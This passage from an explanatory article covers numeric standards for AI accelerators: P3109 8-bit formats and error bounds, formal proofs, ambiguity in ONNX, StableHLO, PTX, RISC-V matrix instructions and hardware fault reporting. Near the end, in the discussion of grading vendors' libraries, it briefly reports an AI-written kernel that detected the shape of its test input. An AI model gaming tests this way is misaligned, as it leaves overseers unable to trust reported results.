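The exact sum of 16 and 1.5 is 17.5, which rounds to 18 in Binary8p4se. The sum of 192 and 96 is 288, which is too large for the format, so the result is either infinity or 224, depending on the saturation rule. The draft also covers stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, so 17.5 would become 18 three times out of four and 16 otherwise. The random bits are an input to the operation, so an auditor who has them can reproduce the result.

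If a chip's maker claims that it implements an operation, the chip must give the defined result for every possible input. Two 8-bit inputs have only 65,536 combinations, so a tester can check them all.

Vendors may also offer approximate versions under different names, as long as they declare how far off the answers can be. They declare this as κ (kappa), the largest error over all inputs, counted in steps between neighbouring numbers in the output format. In Binary8p4se, the numbers after 18 are 20 and 22, so a chip that returns 22 instead of 18 is two steps off. IEEE's draft gives the example of an exponential function that does not return subnormal numbers, the seven smallest positive values in Binary8p4se. It replaces the lowest four with zero and the other three with the smallest normal number. The largest error is four steps, so κ is 4.

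### Does P3109 constrain long sums?

P3109 would hardly constrain the long sums inside matrix units, because compliant chips would not have to provide dot products or block sums. The required operations include addition, multiplication and a combined multiply-and-add. The draft does define the dot product of two blocks, as the exact sum of their products, rounded once. AMD's MI100 already works this way for four products.

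A vendor could offer an approximate dot product and declare a κ so large that almost any answer would be allowed. The earlier example shows why a vendor might need a large κ. The exact sum of 1, −1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁵ is about 0.00000009, but Nvidia's V100 returns 0. That error is tiny compared with the numbers being added, but 32-bit floating-point numbers are so dense near zero that the two answers are about 868 million values apart, so κ would be at least 868 million. In the draft's example of an approximate dot product, the declared κ for most inputs is about 4.3 billion, which allows any finite answer.

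A limit based on the size of the products would be more useful. An appendix suggests one for a sum of eight products with a half-precision running total:

error ≤ |D| ÷ 16 + 0.003637 × (|x₁y₁| + … + |x₈y₈|)

Here D is the exact answer. The first term allows for rounding to an 8-bit output, and the second allows for rounding during the additions. The second term stays large when large products cancel, so the limit remains realistic. However, the draft only recommends such limits.

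Even an exact dot product for each block of 32 would specify only part of a matrix multiplication, because the kernel would still set the order for adding the blocks' totals. A sum of 7,000 products fills about 219 such blocks.

### What machine checking has found

The P3109 group has used formal verification while writing the standard, which is unusual. *Formal Verification of the IEEE P3109 Standard for Binary Floating-Point Formats* (Wintersteiger, 2025) presents an early version of this work. By October 2026, the formal version of the standard contained about 500 theorems, including one establishing that division has a defined result for every input in every format. Software generates the text of the operation definitions from the formal version, so the two can't become inconsistent. Chip designers can run the formal version to produce test cases and correct answers.

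In *FLoPS*, a separate team (Chang, Park and Lim, 2026) rebuilt the standard in Lean, the proof assistant that LARK uses. They proved that the bit patterns in each format correspond exactly to the intended values. They also found several errors in the draft, which the working group then fixed.

Their model produced a new result about a common method for recovering rounding errors, called FastTwoSum. It takes two numbers, a and b, with a normally the larger, and rounds after each step:

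s = a + b, z = s − a, t = b − z

For 16 and 1.5, s is 18, z is 2 and t is −0.5. Adding s and t without rounding gives 17.5, the correct sum. Chang and colleagues proved that the method also works when the first sum is too large and the chip returns its largest number instead. For 192 and 96, s is 224, z is 32 and t is 64, so s + t is 288, the correct sum, and a program could recover what was cut off. But they found that known guarantees for a related method, which splits a number into two parts, fail in formats with only one significant bit, so programmers can't assume that methods proved for longer formats will work in the shortest ones.

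These proofs make P3109 a better source of specifications than a vendor's manual, because verification software can use its definitions directly. Someone still has to show that a particular chip follows the definitions. Chang and colleagues report that compliant accelerators are in development.

### ONNX and its safety profile

ONNX is an open file format for moving models between frameworks and chips. Microsoft and Facebook introduced it in 2017, and PyTorch can export models to it. A file contains the graph of operations, the data types, the weights and the version of the operators it uses. Once ONNX has published an operator as stable, later versions cannot change its meaning.

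The specification does not prescribe a method of calculation. Software may run the graph directly, compile it or replace parts of it with optimised kernels. The same model and input are "expected to produce the same output", but the specification does not define how closely the outputs of two implementations must match.

ONNX also leaves open some choices that affect which model runs. If a file lists a weight both as a stored value and as an input, the software may or may not let whoever runs the model replace the stored value. An auditor who has checked the hash of such a file therefore can't be sure that the run used the weights inside it. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a file also doesn't automatically check it against the specification.

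Operator descriptions can be ambiguous as well. ONNX's summary of convolution, the main operation in many image-recognition networks, is little more than that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output. In mathematics, convolution reverses the filter before sliding it along the input. Neural networks normally don't. With the input 1, 2, 3 and the filter 1, 0, the two readings give different results:

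- **Filter reversed:** 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, then 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3.
- **Filter not reversed:** 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, then 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2.

Engineers who know the field will choose the second reading, but a safety certifier can't rely on everyone knowing the convention. In *SONNX*, a 2026 talk at a chip-design conference, Jenn argued that certification needs a stricter version of ONNX. The SONNX working group is writing one as a profile, a set of restrictions and clarifications that stays within the original standard. The profile describes each operator in words, with a mathematical formula and worked examples. The formula for convolution specifies which input each filter value multiplies, so it can be read only one way.

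*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an offshoot of the project, gives each operator two formal specifications. The first defines the mathematics, and the second is a step-by-step program that the researchers have proved consistent with it. A tool turns that program into C code. The C code also specifies the order of addition, which the ONNX description does not. It is meant for systems where certainty matters more than speed, and the proofs don't cover the parallel kernels that accelerators need.

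SONNX is at an early stage. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes the work of one member company, which had two papers accepted at verification conferences in 2026. Its likely users are car and aircraft makers, who, under rules such as ISO 26262, have to document how their hardware and software behave.

### StableHLO

StableHLO describes models at a similar level to ONNX, but it is a set of operations meant for passing models from frameworks to compilers. It is part of OpenXLA, the open-source project that also develops XLA. Google's JAX framework produces StableHLO, and the XLA and IREE compilers accept it. The project promises that a saved program will keep its meaning in new versions of StableHLO for five years.

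StableHLO is more explicit than ONNX about what it leaves open. Its specification states that the order of additions in a sum depends on the implementation and warns that floating-point results can therefore differ. In the four-bit example from the start, a compiler could add 16, 0.75 and 0.75 and get either 16 or 18, and the specification would allow both results.

For matrix multiplication, a program can specify the number format of the running total and whether the chip may use less precision for some of the additions. A developer could use these settings to rule out, for example, the H100's low-precision 8-bit unit. The program still can't specify which products the chip adds together or how it rounds them. Compiler settings matter too, since XLA's default permission to use extra precision contributed to the problems with Claude's token selection.

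### Nvidia's PTX and the RISC-V alternative

PTX, Nvidia's documented instruction language, specifies which instructions software may use, which matrix sizes they accept and how threads share data. It does not specify how matrix units round or in what order they add numbers.

Nvidia alone decides what goes into PTX. PTX code written for one GPU generation normally runs on later ones, but the H100's fastest matrix instructions work only on that generation. Blackwell has a different set, so programmers who want full speed on it have to rewrite their kernels.

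RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company may use without paying a fee. RISC-V International manages the process by which its members develop extensions together and then vote to ratify them. Two of its groups have been working on matrix instructions. The Integrated Matrix Extension would reuse the registers that RISC-V processors already have for vectors, which are short lists of numbers. The Attached Matrix Extension would add separate storage for blocks of a matrix, which takes more circuitry but suits larger accelerators. Both were still in development in 2025.

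T-Head (Alibaba's chip division) and the Chinese company SpacemiT have published their own matrix instructions without waiting for a standard. If their customers write a lot of software for these instructions, the standard may have to compete with them.

RISC-V's vector instructions, ratified in 2021, include two for adding up a vector of floating-point numbers. The ordered one adds the numbers one after another, so every compliant chip gets the same result. The unordered one is faster because it lets the chip's designer choose how to group the numbers. The grouping must stay the same for vectors of the same type and length, so results are repeatable on one chip but may differ on another. A matrix extension could offer the same choice, although an ordered sum of 7,000 products would give up most of the speed of a matrix unit.

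A company can implement an open instruction set such as RISC-V with secret circuits, because the standard constrains only the results that software can observe. That may be enough for an auditor, provided the standard defines those results fully.

### Reporting faults in a common format

OCP has also worked on hardware faults. In 2022 AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia formed an OCP group to study silent data corruption, and OCP has since funded university research on the problem. Companies had previously investigated such faults mostly on their own, with different tests and ways of counting them.

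Other OCP documents deal with errors that a chip does detect. In its requirements for GPUs and other accelerators, OCP asks vendors to record errors in CPER, a format that server firmware already uses. A data centre operator could then monitor chips from several vendors with one program and compare how often different chip models fail.

Errors can't be reported in a common format unless something detects them, and the usual health readings looked normal on ByteDance's defective GPUs. A common format would help more if chips or training software also recorded failed arithmetic checks, such as those ByteDance's AEGIS system runs.

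Standard tests would also be useful. If several operators ran the same published tests on the same schedule, they could compare their fault rates, which is hard when each company screens its chips differently. The test inputs would need to change regularly to cover more kinds of fault.

### How much should a standard fix?

With tighter standards, an auditor could calculate what a chip should return without spending months on experiments. A software developer could move a model to another vendor's chip and get the same answers. A researcher could base a proof on a definition that the vendor had promised to follow.

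Vendors have good reasons to resist a single rule. Stricter rounding takes up space on the chip, and the best compromise keeps changing. A standard written around the H100's 8-bit arithmetic would have locked in a low precision that Nvidia has since raised. The suggested scaling rule for MX blocks also worked poorly for some training runs. Fitzgibbon and colleagues let implementers choose the scale for a result block because existing systems use too many methods for one to suit them all.

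Testing chips from outside may not be a reliable way round the disagreement, because vendors could game the tests. In an abstract for a talk at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, the mathematician James Demmel proposes grading vendors' matrix libraries by their accuracy. Some of these libraries now imitate 64-bit arithmetic on low-precision matrix units, which is faster but may be less accurate. A library that computes in the conventional way would get an A, while one that uses a faster method with weaker error guarantees might get a C. But the libraries are secret and the tests are public, so a vendor could make its library detect the tests and calculate more accurately during them, much as one AI-written kernel detected the shape of its test input.

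A more practical compromise would be for vendors to publish each chip's arithmetic rules without agreeing on common ones. Researchers have already written the H100's rules as a program, and vendors could publish such a program for each new chip. Auditors and verifiers would then have most of what they need, but they would still need to know the order in which the vendor's library combines the sums.

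This wouldn't make different chips give identical answers, and the vendor would have to treat any departure from the published rule as a defect. But it would reveal little to competitors about chips on sale, since they can already test those. The gain would be larger for accelerators that companies build for themselves rather than sell, though those companies have the least reason to publish anything.
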